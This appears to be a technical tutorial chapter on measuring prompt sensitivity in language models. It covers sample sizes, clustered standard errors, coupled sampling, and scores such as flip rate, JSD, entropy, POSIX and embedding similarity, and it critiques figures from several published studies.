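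If a model answers immediately, the tester can get the approval rate without sampling, from the probability that the first token is "yes". A reasoning model writes a trace first, and the probability of "yes" may vary greatly from one trace to another. Its approval rate is the average of that probability over all the traces it could write, so the tester has to sample complete outputs.

### Telling 90% from 75%

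Suppose the model approves the original claim 90% of the time and the rewording 75% of the time. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For a single pair of prompts, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

K = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where K is the number of outputs per prompt and p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and stand for the 5% level and the 80% power. The sampling variances are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the squared difference is 0.0225. So

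K = 7.85 × 0.2775 / 0.0225 ≈ 97

or about 100 outputs for each prompt. With only ten each, the standard error of the difference would be 17 points, which is more than the difference itself. Smaller effects quickly become expensive: telling 90% from 82.5% takes about 330 outputs per prompt.

### Dividing a budget

These 100 outputs answer a question about one claim and one rewording. Most testers want to know how the model reacts to rewording in general, and for that they need many claims. Let n be the number of items, K the number of outputs per prompt, ω² the variance of the true effect from item to item, and σ₁² and σ₂² the average sampling variances for the two versions. By Miller's analysis, the standard error of the average effect is

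SE = √{[ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²) / K] / n}

Sampling more outputs per prompt reduces only the second term in the square brackets, while adding items reduces the whole expression. The table shows different ways of dividing 2,000 outputs per version, assuming that the true effects have a standard deviation of 20 points (ω² = 0.04) and that each sampling variance is 1/6.

| Items | Outputs per prompt | Standard error of the average effect |
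|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4.7 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1.9 points |
| 400 | 5 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |

With 20 items, even an unlimited number of outputs would only reduce the error to 4.5 points. We would know almost exactly how the model treats those 20 claims, but very little about how it treats other claims.

How much repeats help depends on how large sampling noise is relative to the differences between questions. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, the noise was usually larger. For two training runs that started from the same saved version of a model, it was about six times as large, measured in standard errors. Two wordings given to one model may be as closely matched as those runs, in which case a few repeats per prompt would help a lot. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so a small pilot is the best way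 to find out how much repeats would help.

The formula favours one output per prompt, but collecting more makes it possible to separate sampling noise from a real effect on an item, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs. Extra outputs also require only computing, whereas extra items take time to write and check.

A third reason is that a signed average can hide over-sensitivity. If a rewording raises approval by 20 points for half the claims and lowers it by 20 for the rest, the average effect is zero. To catch this, a tester has to measure the size of each change, for example by squaring it, and noise then matters more. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separates two kinds of noise in such scores. For a fixed total number of outputs, one stays constant however the tester divides them among items, and the other falls as repeats per item increase.

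Extra model calls should go first to more items, then to more wordings of each item, and last to repeated outputs. Each item should have several rewordings, because a single one may be unrepresentative. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined how best to divide calls when estimating accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. Differences between items made up about 80% of the variance, so adding items took priority. Once the pool of items ran out, spreading further calls over four versions of the prompt eventually halved the error, while the error with a single version stopped falling. An invariance test needs several wordings even more, because it tests the effect of wording.

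A reasonable plan for 6,000 outputs is to test 300 items, each with the original prompt and four rewordings, and sample four outputs per prompt. The tester can then collect 100 new outputs per prompt for any items that show striking changes. These should replace the old outputs, because the largest changes in a small sample are partly due to chance.

Testers can also use early results to decide which items get the remaining outputs. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluations should measure, proposes a small first round and then further outputs in proportion to each item's standard deviation. An item with a 50% approval rate would get five outputs for every three that go to an item at 90%. An item with no variation in the first round would get no further outputs, which is risky because a model that approves a claim 90% of the time will say "yes" five times in a row in 59% of cases. Cheng,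 Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, use disagreement between repeated runs to bound the error. With 1,100 outputs per configuration on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, their median confidence interval was 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling.

### Error bars clustered by item

Twenty outputs to one claim are not twenty independent observations of how the model handles claims. If the claim is easy, nearly all of them will be right. Treating them as independent makes the error bars too narrow, a mistake that statisticians call pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard formula for the damage:

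design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of outputs per item and ρ is the correlation between outputs to the same item. With 50 claims, 20 outputs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The 1,000 outputs then carry as much information about the average approval rate as about 95 independent ones.

The remedy is to compute one difference per item, the share of "yes" answers before the edit minus the share after it. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. Using differences also removes the variation that comes from some claims being easier than others. If an item has several rewordings, its difference is the average across them.

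Items can form clusters too. DROP, the reading dataset from the previous section, has many questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for this clustering, the standard error for one model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Similarly, 100 expense claims written under ten policies form only ten clusters if the question is how the model handles policies in general. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and clustered standard errors from tables of item results.

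### Coupled sampling

In coupled sampling, the tester uses the same random draws for both prompts, so that part of the sampling noise cancels. One way to draw a token is to add a random number g_i to the logarithm of each token's probability p_i and pick the token with the highest total:

token = argmax_i (log p_i + g_i)

If the g_i are drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, each token is selected with exactly its probability p_i. The tester reuses the same g_i at each output position for the second prompt. This changes how the outputs are paired but not the output distribution for either prompt.

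For a model that answers with one word, two prompts that each have a 70% approval rate now always get the same answer, whereas independent draws gave different answers 42% of the time. With rates of 90% and 75%, the answers differ only 15% of the time, and in those cases the original prompt always gets the "yes". The variance of the difference falls from 0.2775 to 0.1275, which reduces the required sample from 97 outputs per prompt to about 45.

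Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, developed the method to compare two models on one prompt. The same algebra applies to one model on two prompts, but they did not test that case. When comparing two small Llama models on computer science questions, coupling needed 40% fewer samples for the same accuracy, and up to 75% fewer for very similar models. For very different models, the scores were uncorrelated and coupling did not reduce the number of samples needed.

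Long outputs are harder to couple. Once the two texts differ by one token, the model computes later probabilities from different contexts, and if one text has an extra word, each later random draw applies to a different point in the sentence. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) reused the same draws before and after altering a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. In one text, the museum was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre. In its counterpart, the city was Rome, but the year also changed to 1108 and the founder to Pope Hadrian. Some of these changes may be side effects of altering the model, but Ravfogel and colleagues note that small differences in token choice accumulate quickly.

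The method of sharing randomness also matters. Another common sampler lines up the tokens on a scale from 0 to 1, gives each a width equal to its probability, and picks the one where a random number lands. If an edit to the prompt moves probability between two tokens, the boundaries of all the tokens between them shift, so the same random number can pick a different token after the edit. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) therefore recommends maximal coupling, which makes the two draws agree as often as the two distributions allow. This coupling requires both distributions at each draw.

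Coupling changes the flip rate but not the average difference in approval. In the example with 90% and 75% approval, independent outputs differ in 30% of pairs and coupled outputs in 15%. A report that gives a flip rate must therefore state how the tester paired the outputs. A significance test, such as a permutation test, also has to keep the pairs together.

The two prompts in a pair should share a seed, but the seed should change for each item and each repeat. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that using one seed for all questions in a run made groups of questions right or wrong together, because the same random numbers pushed answers toward the same letter. When every answer had its own seed, Ali's test detected no such pattern in twelve runs.

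Coupling requires control over the sampler or access to the probabilities of all possible next tokens. With an open model, it can be as simple as running both prompts with the same seed, since the default sampler in the PyTorch software library uses the Gumbel method. Ravfogel and colleagues can reconstruct suitable random draws for an existing text, but they need the model's token scores. On a commercial service with a seed setting, a tester can first check the seed by sending the same prompt twice with it. If the outputs often differ, the seed won't reliably couple two different prompts, and independent samples are safer.

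## Scoring short answers and token probabilities

After collecting the outputs, the tester needs to score how much an edit changed them. Short answers can be scored by counting them or comparing their probabilities. Suppose we collect 20 outputs for each of four versions of the expense claim. The model approves the original 18 times, the rewording 16 times, the claim from the new restaurant 15 times and the $62 claim 3 times. These invented numbers show how the common scores differ.

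### Flip rate

The simplest score is the flip rate:

flip rate = (items whose answer differs between the two prompts) / (all items)

Counting flips needs only the text of the answers, so it works on any system. With repeated outputs, the tester can compare majority answers. The majority is "yes" for the original, the rewording and the new restaurant, and "no" at $62, so only the price edit counts as a flip. This method misses the fall from 90% to 75% approval at the new restaurant. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Compared to What?*, using the example of a probability of "yes" that falls from 0.95 to 0.85. They find that scores computed from probabilities detect small effects much better.

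Comparing single outputs instead of majorities detects such shifts, but it also picks up sampling noise. Answers to the original and the new restaurant would differ 30% of the time, but two answers to the original would already differ 18% of the time.

Two models with the same flip rate can also differ in how well their answers before an edit predict their answers after it. The phi coefficient, which Yang and colleagues also test, measures this as the correlation between the two sets of answers. Suppose the answers to 10 of 100 claims flip, five in each direction. If the other 90 answers are evenly split between "yes" and "no", phi is 0.8. If they are all "yes", phi is about −0.05, and the answer before the edit is almost no help in predicting the answer after it.

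When each item has several wordings, a tester can report the share of items that get the same answer under all of them. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) calls this output consistency and computes it over five prompt templates. Like contrast consistency, it can be compared only between sets of the same size.

### Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence

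Let P be the output distribution for the original prompt and Q the one for the changed prompt. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) from P to Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_k P(k) log₂[P(k) / Q(k)]

where k runs over the possible answers. For the rewording, this is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2), or 0.053 bits. In the other direction, from the rewording to the original, it is 0.064 bits, so the tester has to state which prompt came first.

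KL also has no upper limit. If the model had rejected the $62 claim all 20 times, Q(yes) would be zero and KL would be infinite, even if the model approves such claims once in every 50 outputs.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) solves both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

For the original and the rewording, M gives "yes" a probability of 85%. The KL is 0.0157 bits from the original to M and 0.0130 bits from the rewording to M, so the JSD, which is their average, is about 0.014 bits. Swapping the two prompts doesn't change the result. The JSD is also always finite, because M gives some probability to any answer that is possible under either prompt. If there were no approvals at $62, the JSD between that prompt and the original would be 0.758 bits.

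| Version | Approvals out of 20 | Majority answer | KL from the original, bits | JSD from the original, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Rewording | 16 | Yes | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| Different restaurant | 15 | Yes | 0.105 | 0.029 |
| Higher price | 3 | No | 2.018 | 0.459 |

JSD doesn't rise in proportion to the change in approval. The price edit moves approval five times as far as the restaurant edit (75 points versus 15), but its JSD is about 16 times as high.

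JSD also doesn't show the direction of a change. It would still be 0.459 if the two approval rates were swapped, so a sensitivity test should report the signed change in approval as well, which here is −75 points. For an edit that can go either way, such as raising or lowering a price, Yang and colleagues code the two directions as +1 and −1 and fit a regression. The slope gives the size and direction of the effect.

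Small samples inflate JSD. If two prompts both had a true approval rate of 90%, samples of 20 would usually contain different numbers of approvals, and the average JSD would be about 0.02 bits. The rewording's JSD of 0.014 bits is below that average, so these outputs are no evidence that the rewording had any effect.

A JSD from another source is easy to misread because the units vary. The maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and about 0.69 (ln 2) with natural logarithms. The SciPy library's function uses natural logarithms by default and returns the square root of the divergence, so it would give 0.10 for our rewording instead of 0.014.

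With access to token probabilities, a tester can compute JSD over the whole vocabulary for the next token, without generating any text. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for prompts with and without information about the user's identity. It uses JSD rather than KL because a token such as a culturally specific film title may be likely under one prompt and have almost no probability under the other. In the high-divergence cases inspected in the paper, 20 tokens out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for over 90% of the JSD. The method covers only the next token, so if every output begins with "The", the JSD will be near zero however much the rest differs.

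### Entropy of pooled answers

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 bits if one answer is certain and 1 bit if two answers are equally likely. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use it to score many wordings at once. They average the distributions for all wordings of a prompt and divide the entropy of this average by its maximum:

sensitivity = −Σ_c p̄(c) ln p̄(c) / ln C

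Here p̄(c) is the average probability of answer c across the wordings, and C is the number of possible answers. The score runs from 0 to 1 and needs no labelled data.

Pooled answers can vary because the wording changes the output distribution or because the model gives varied answers to each wording. A model that outputs "yes" half the time under every wording scores 1, the maximum, even though the wording has no effect. Errica and colleagues note that a random predictor would score about 1.

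Subtracting the average entropy within the wordings removes the sampling noise:

effect of wording = H(p̄) − average of H(p_q) over all wordings q

where H is the entropy and p_q the distribution for wording q. For the evenly split model, this is 1 − 1 = 0. For the original claim and its rewording, the pooled approval rate is 85%, with an entropy of 0.6098 bits. The entropies within the two wordings are 0.4690 and 0.7219, which average 0.5955. The difference is 0.014 bits, so about 98% of the pooled entropy is sampling noise.

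This difference is the JSD from the table. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) derives the identity for any number of distributions, so the same formula works for any number of wordings. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) uses a similar split, with clarifications of an ambiguous question instead of rewordings.

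Errica and colleagues largely avoid the problem by setting the temperature to zero, fixing the seed and collecting one answer for each of 30 wordings. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the entropy within each wording is zero and there is nothing to subtract. However, their score, like the flip rate, then does not detect shifts that leave the most likely answer unchanged. It would be 0 for the original claim and the rewording. Applying the formula to outputs at a higher temperature, without the subtraction, gives 0.610 for the same pair.

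The subtraction needs several outputs per wording. With only one, the measured entropy within each wording is always zero, so all the sampling noise counts as an effect of wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how slowly this error shrinks as outputs are added. It measures the share of the total variation in outputs that lies between wordings, using variance instead of entropy. With n outputs per wording, the expected share is about 1/n even for a model that ignores wording. On trivia questions, Llama 2-Chat's share was 38% with two wordings and six outputs each, and 53.5% with six wordings and two outputs each. The expected shares without any effect of wording were about 17% and 50%, so the larger figure is weaker evidence of an effect.

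At temperature zero, the sensitivity score can help find faults in a prompt. Errica and colleagues had Llama 3 sort questions into six classes, and the ten questions with the highest scores all asked for dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?" The model put these questions in the right class in 152 of 300 attempts. After the team added a sentence to the prompt saying that dates belong to the class "Number", it was right in 259. The original instruction had been unclear about dates, and the model classified these questions differently depending on the prompt's wording.

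Their other score, consistency, compares items instead of wordings. For two items with the same right answer, it is one minus the total variation distance:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ_c |p̄(c) − p̄′(c)|

where p̄ and p̄′ are the pooled distributions for the two items. If the $42 claim has a pooled approval rate of 85% and the $48 claim one of 60%, their consistency is 0.75. High consistency together with high sensitivity suggests that rewordings cause the same mistakes on every item, which points to the prompt. If both are low, the model gives stable answers but treats similar items differently. The always-"yes" model scores perfectly on both, with a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1.

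### POSIX

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure how much the probability of a response changes when another wording replaces the prompt that produced it. Their score for one item with N wordings is

ψ = 1/[N(N − 1)] × Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) × |log[P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j)]|

where x_i is a wording, y_j is the model's response to wording x_j, and L_j is the length of that response in tokens. Dividing by the length makes long and short responses comparable. POSIX is the average of ψ over all items.

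If the model answers "yes" to both the original claim and the rewording, ψ is ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12. For the new restaurant it is 0.18. The score registers a change in probability even when the two responses are identical. But it also depends on which responses the model gives. The rewording gets a "no" 20% of the time, and if that happens while the original gets a "yes", ψ rises to 0.41. Above temperature zero, averaging over several responses to each wording is safer.

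Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the original prompt and 20 variants for each type of prompt change. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the chat version of Llama 3 scored 1.05 for template changes and 0.13 for paraphrases. On open-ended instructions, paraphrases had the larger effect, with a score of 0.41 compared with 0.15 for template changes. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 1.05 means that the probability per token typically changed by a factor of nearly three.

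Some of the high template score may come from formatting. A template that leads the model to write "(B)" instead of "B" changes the probability of the response but not the choice. The paper says that responses with the same meaning can get very different probabilities, and it counts this as sensitivity. That is a drawback for an invariance test, which checks whether the meaning stays the same.

The method also takes a lot of computation. With 21 wordings, it requires 441 probabilities per item, or over six million for each type of edit across the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU.

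### What access each score needs

| Score | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | The text of one answer per prompt, or of several for a majority |
| KL and JSD | The probabilities of the possible answers, or enough repeated outputs to estimate them |
| Entropy-based sensitivity | The text of one answer for each of many wordings at temperature zero; several per wording at higher temperatures |
| POSIX | The probability of any given text as a response to any prompt |

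Some commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. If "no" isn't on the list, its probability is small but unknown, and setting it to zero can make the KL divergence infinite. POSIX is usually practical only with open models.

Scores computed with access to a model's probabilities are not interchangeable with scores computed from its outputs alone. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, built two versions of a stability score for models that write programs. One weights each program that passes its tests by the model's probability of writing it, and the other uses only the pass rate. Across 14 models, the two versions had a correlation of about 0.72, so they broadly agreed but would rank some models differently.

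### Reading the answer from the output

All these scores are reliable only if the tester has read each answer correctly. Suppose the model approves the claim 18 times out of 20 under both the original and the rewording, but phrases six approvals of the rewording as "The policy covers the full amount". A program that searches for the word "yes" and counts everything else as "no" finds only 12 approvals for the rewording. The JSD is then 0.091 bits, three times that of the new restaurant, although the model's decisions are the same.

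Errors in extracting the answer can also hide an effect. If the program searches for "covered", it will count "not covered" as an approval of the $62 claim, and the model will appear less sensitive to the prompt than it is.

Comparing the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no" avoids text matching but can mislead when both are unlikely. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.3% and "no" 0.1%, because the model will probably begin its answer with "The". Rescaling the two to add up to 100% gives 75% approval, based on only 0.4% of the distribution. The tester should report the total probability of the answer tokens and switch to complete outputs when it is low.

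*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compares scoring by token probabilities with scoring by text matching on six Llama models. The experiments used ten minimal prompts, which gave no instructions, and ten prompts that stated the task and the possible labels. With the minimal prompts, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B classified the sentiment of film reviews with 69.2% accuracy by token probabilities, but only 4.1% by text matching. The model often continued the text without writing a label.

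Stating the task and the labels in the prompt often reduced the apparent sensitivity. On MMLU questions scored by token probabilities, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy across the ten prompts fell from 14.4 points to 0.6. On a set of news articles, however, clear instructions lowered accuracy for all the models under the same scoring. Vague prompts explain part of the sensitivity found in earlier work, but clear instructions don't reliably remove it.

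Outputs without a readable answer need their own category, such as the "N/A" class that Errica and colleagues add. This is better than counting them as "no", but it also means that an edit that only makes the model ramble will raise the sensitivity score. Reporting the share of unreadable outputs for each version of the prompt makes such cases visible.

### "Flaw or Artifact?"

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks at temperature zero, with 12 prompt templates each that varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format. They scored the results with conventional methods, using token probabilities for multiple-choice questions, word overlap for questions about stories, and a program that checks mathematical answers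 for equivalence. They also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and had it judge whether the two answers matched.

The biggest difference was on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when scored by token probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was only 0.5 points when the judge scored the answers. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable with the judge, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Two older models showed the same pattern, so the improvement didn't come from newer models being more robust.

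The paper reports that Gemma 2's accuracy with the judge still varied by 17 points across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.5. These figures cannot both be right, because 12 values with a range of 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. The range is probably the mistake, since a table of results with two different judges also gives a standard deviation of about 0.5.

Using the judge made almost no difference on the mathematics benchmark, where the rank correlation was 0.96 either way, so a good matching program can be as reliable as a judge. For multiple-choice questions, the comparison changed both what was scored and how, because the conventional method used token probabilities while the judge read complete responses. Some templates asked for a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]", which makes a bare letter an unlikely next token. The results show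 that the conventional scores were misleading, but not how much of the error came from matching text too strictly.

A model's accuracy can also stay stable while its answers change, because it can fail different questions under different templates. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's responses to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The models were either right under every template or wrong under every template on only 73% of questions, and on only 52% in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The choice of template could therefore decide the result for about a quarter of the questions, although the team takes these figures as evidence that templates have little effect. The figures may also understate how much the answers change, because a model that gave 12 different wrong answers to a question would count as stable.

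The templates also left the text of the questions unchanged, so the study is good evidence about instructions and answer formats. It doesn't test the effect of rewording the facts, as we did when we paraphrased the expense policy.

Judges also make errors. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with the human markers was 0.92 overall but 0.67 for the questions about stories, where the markers also disagreed more with one another. The choice of judge mattered in one case. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o mini judged them.

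The wording of the judging prompt can also affect a judge's verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models to choose the better of two responses, using two judging prompts with the same meaning. The majority choice was the same under both prompts for eight of ten questions with GPT-4o mini and for seven with GPT-4.1 mini. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better response is harder than comparing a response with a known answer. Still, the judging prompt should be identical for every version of an item, and it shouldn't reveal which version produced the response.

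Some tasks can be scored without a judge or text matching. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) tests whether the format of a written theory affects the program that a model builds from it. It requires the same strict output format in every condition and runs the finished programs on a fixed set of numbers. For the expense claim, the tester could similarly require a single field limited to "yes" or "no". The tester should then read a sample of outputs from each version by hand, since a format that works for the original prompt may fail for the reworded one.

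## Scoring free text with embeddings, clusters and word overlap

Suppose the expense-claim prompt ends with "Write the employee a short reply" instead of "Answer yes or no". The model might write "We'll add the $42 to your next pay" in one output and "Your dinner was within the limit, so we can approve the claim" in another. Both replies make the same decision, but a flip rate on the raw text would count them as different. That flip rate would be close to 100% even for repeated outputs from the same prompt. The tester needs a score that changes only when the substance does, which here means the decision, the amount and any conditions.

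Testers usually count the words that two outputs share, compare the outputs' embeddings, cluster the outputs by meaning, or have a language model judge them. Any of these methods can mistake a refusal for an approval, so it is important to measure how often that happens.

### Shared words, steps and syntax trees

The simplest score is Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. "Approve the claim" and "Do not approve the claim" share three of five distinct words, so their overlap is 0.6. "Approve the claim" and "Reimburse this expense" have an overlap of zero, although both tell the company to pay. The contradictory pair therefore scores higher than the pair that agrees. The problem is worse in longer texts. If a reply has 60 distinct words and a second version only adds "not", the overlap is 60/61, or 0.98.

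Two older scores, ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translations, also compare sequences of words. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU measures how many of one text's sequences, usually up to four words long, also appear in the other. These scores can still miss a reversal in meaning, because adding a negation leaves most sequences intact. "Approve the claim" and "Do not approve the claim" score 0.75 on ROUGE-1, 0.67 on ROUGE-2 and 0.75 on ROUGE-L (as F1 scores, which combine the share of each text that matches the other). "Approve the claim" and "Reimburse this expense" score zero on all three, although their meanings are similar.

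If the output is a procedure, a tester can match steps instead of words, and some testers compare reasoning traces this way. Suppose that in two replies to an employee's claim, the model checks the receipt and compares the price with the limit, but then approves the claim in one and refuses it in the other. The replies match on two of the three steps but differ on the decision, which is the step the employee cares about.

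For code, a tester can compare syntax trees, which break each expression into operations and their parts. This ignores differences in layout and, with some preparation, in variable names. But a small change to the tree can affect the program's behavior more than a larger one. Suppose a model writes the company's limit as `amount <= 50`. Changing this to `amount < 50` alters one point in the tree, and the program now rejects a $50 meal. The version `not (amount > 50)` differs more from the original tree but makes all the same decisions. Running the programs on a set of prices that includes exactly $50 is a safer way to compare them.

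### Cosine similarity of embeddings

Embeddings can give a high score to texts that share no words. We can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity.

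To compare two prompts, the tester embeds every output and averages the similarity over all pairs with one output from each prompt. This average means little by itself, because repeated outputs to one prompt also differ. Suppose the average similarity is 0.90 among outputs to the original claim, 0.88 among outputs to the rewording, and 0.87 between the two sets. The average distance between the sets is 0.13, but the distance within them is already 0.11. A better score subtracts this baseline:

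shift = ½(W_A + W_B) − B

where W_A and W_B are the average similarities within the two sets, leaving out each output's comparison with itself, and B is the average between them. Here the shift is 0.89 − 0.87, or 0.02.

If all the embeddings have length 1, the expected shift is half the squared distance between the average embeddings for the two prompts, so it is zero for any edit that leaves the average unchanged. For example, if an edit made half the replies more generous and the other half stricter, the effects could cancel out in the average.

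In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) average the cosine distances between a model's responses to different paraphrases of the same task, without subtracting a baseline. They call this method Prompt-Based Semantic Shift (PBSS). They tested nine models, all now old, on ten tasks at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.3. The mean distance ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5 to 0.65 for GPT-Neo, a small model from before instruction tuning became common.

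The models ranked similarly with all three embedding models, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that PBSS measures a real property of the models rather than noise. The agreement makes it unlikely that the ranking depends on one embedding model, but it can't rule out sampling noise, because all three embedded the same outputs. GPT-Neo might write texts that differ just as much if it received the same prompt twice. The differences between models remained at a temperature of 0.2, where sampling noise is smaller, but without repeated outputs for the same prompt we can't tell how much of each score comes from the paraphrasing.

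PBSS also counts changes in tone, structure and style, even though an invariance test allows them. Some of these changes may be correct responses to the prompt. In the paper's opening example, one prompt asks for "a brief explanation" of a scan for a junior physician, while its supposed equivalent asks the model to "walk me through this scan" as if the user were a trainee. The second prompt does not ask for brevity, so a longer answer would be appropriate.

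Symonov, Palagin and Symonov (2026), in *Geometric and Topological Structure of LLM Responses under Prompt Variations*, do report a baseline. The table gives their mean cosine distances between outputs:

| Type of query | Same prompt repeated | Paraphrased | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Logical | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Instructions | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Restructuring, such as changing the order of instructions, had a larger effect than paraphrasing for two of the three types. But the evidence is thin, because each row probably averages only two queries. The standard deviations reported for a count in the same table are mostly 0.707, 1.414 and 2.121, which are the values for two whole numbers that differ by 1, 2 or 3.

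The baseline also seems to come from runs at a temperature near zero. At a higher temperature, outputs for the same prompt were about 0.05 to 0.10 apart. Symonov and colleagues don't give the temperature for the edited prompts, and if it was higher, sampling noise could explain much of the difference. They also don't name the model they tested or the embedding model, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

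### ΔRCI and conversation history

A tester can also measure how the output depends on earlier messages in the conversation. Laxman (2026), in *Context Curves Behavior*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, proposes a cosine-based score for this called ΔRCI (Delta Relational Coherence Index). The experiments used a series of 30 prompts about consciousness and another about a patient with a heart attack. Each prompt ran under three conditions. In the TRUE condition, the model received the earlier conversation in order. In SCRAMBLED, it received the same messages in random order, and in COLD, it received no history. The basic formula is

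ΔRCI = RCI(TRUE) − RCI(COLD)

where RCI is the average cosine similarity between each prompt and the response to it.

Laxman used this formula only for the philosophy prompts, with the last five turns as history and responses of up to 300 tokens. The medical experiments compared responses with one another, using the full history and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Five of six models scored between 0.30 and 0.38 in the medical experiments, while six of seven scored between −0.07 and 0 in philosophy. Laxman first attributed this gap to the subject matter, but now attributes most of it to the different methods.

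A more basic problem with the high scores is that the TRUE value may be the similarity of each response to itself. For GPT-4o in the medical experiment, the paper gives a TRUE value of 1.000 and a COLD value of 0.701, and the difference of 0.299 is also the raw ΔRCI. Laxman describes the 1.000 as the result of rescaling, but rescaling would normally change the difference as well, so self-comparison is the more likely explanation. ΔRCI would then be 1 minus the similarity between the responses with and without history, and any difference between them would make it positive. The philosophy figures for GPT-5.2 follow the same pattern (1.000 − 0.690 = 0.310), which could explain why it was the only model with a high score on those prompts.

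Laxman's main evidence that ΔRCI measures use of coherent history is that TRUE ranked first, SCRAMBLED second and COLD third in 14 of 16 combinations of model and subject. If each TRUE response was compared with itself, TRUE would come first automatically. The count also doesn't match the tables, which cover 13 combinations and put TRUE above COLD in only six.

Repeated vocabulary could produce the ranking of SCRAMBLED above COLD. Both kinds of history contain the same symptoms, test results and drug names, so responses written with either are likely to repeat them, while a response written without history can't. Length could also contribute. "What is your working diagnosis now?" makes no sense without the earlier messages, so the model may reply with a short request for information instead of a full clinical answer. The embedding model that Laxman used also ignores everything after the first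 256 word pieces by default, so the scores for long medical responses may depend only on how they begin.

A better test would sample several responses under each condition and use the similarity among TRUE responses as the baseline. It would also change only one fact in the history. For the expense claim, an earlier message could state either that the employee attached the receipt or that the employee lost it. The two histories would have nearly the same length and vocabulary, but only the first would justify paying it.

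### Eight similarity measures compared

The choice of embedding model can affect whether an edit seems to change the output. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) built a significance test on similarity scores and tried it with eight similarity measures. They asked a healthcare question with and without a role such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to leave the output unchanged and four others (a comedian, a robot from the future, a reviewer for an AI conference and a child) to change it. Their effect size is the JSD between two sets of similarity scores, one comparing outputs to the original prompt with each other and the other comparing them with outputs to the edited prompt.

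| Similarity measure | Medical roles with a significant effect | Their effect sizes | Other roles with a significant effect | Their effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada embeddings | 0 of 4 | 0.17–0.21 | 3 of 4 | 0.24–0.33 |
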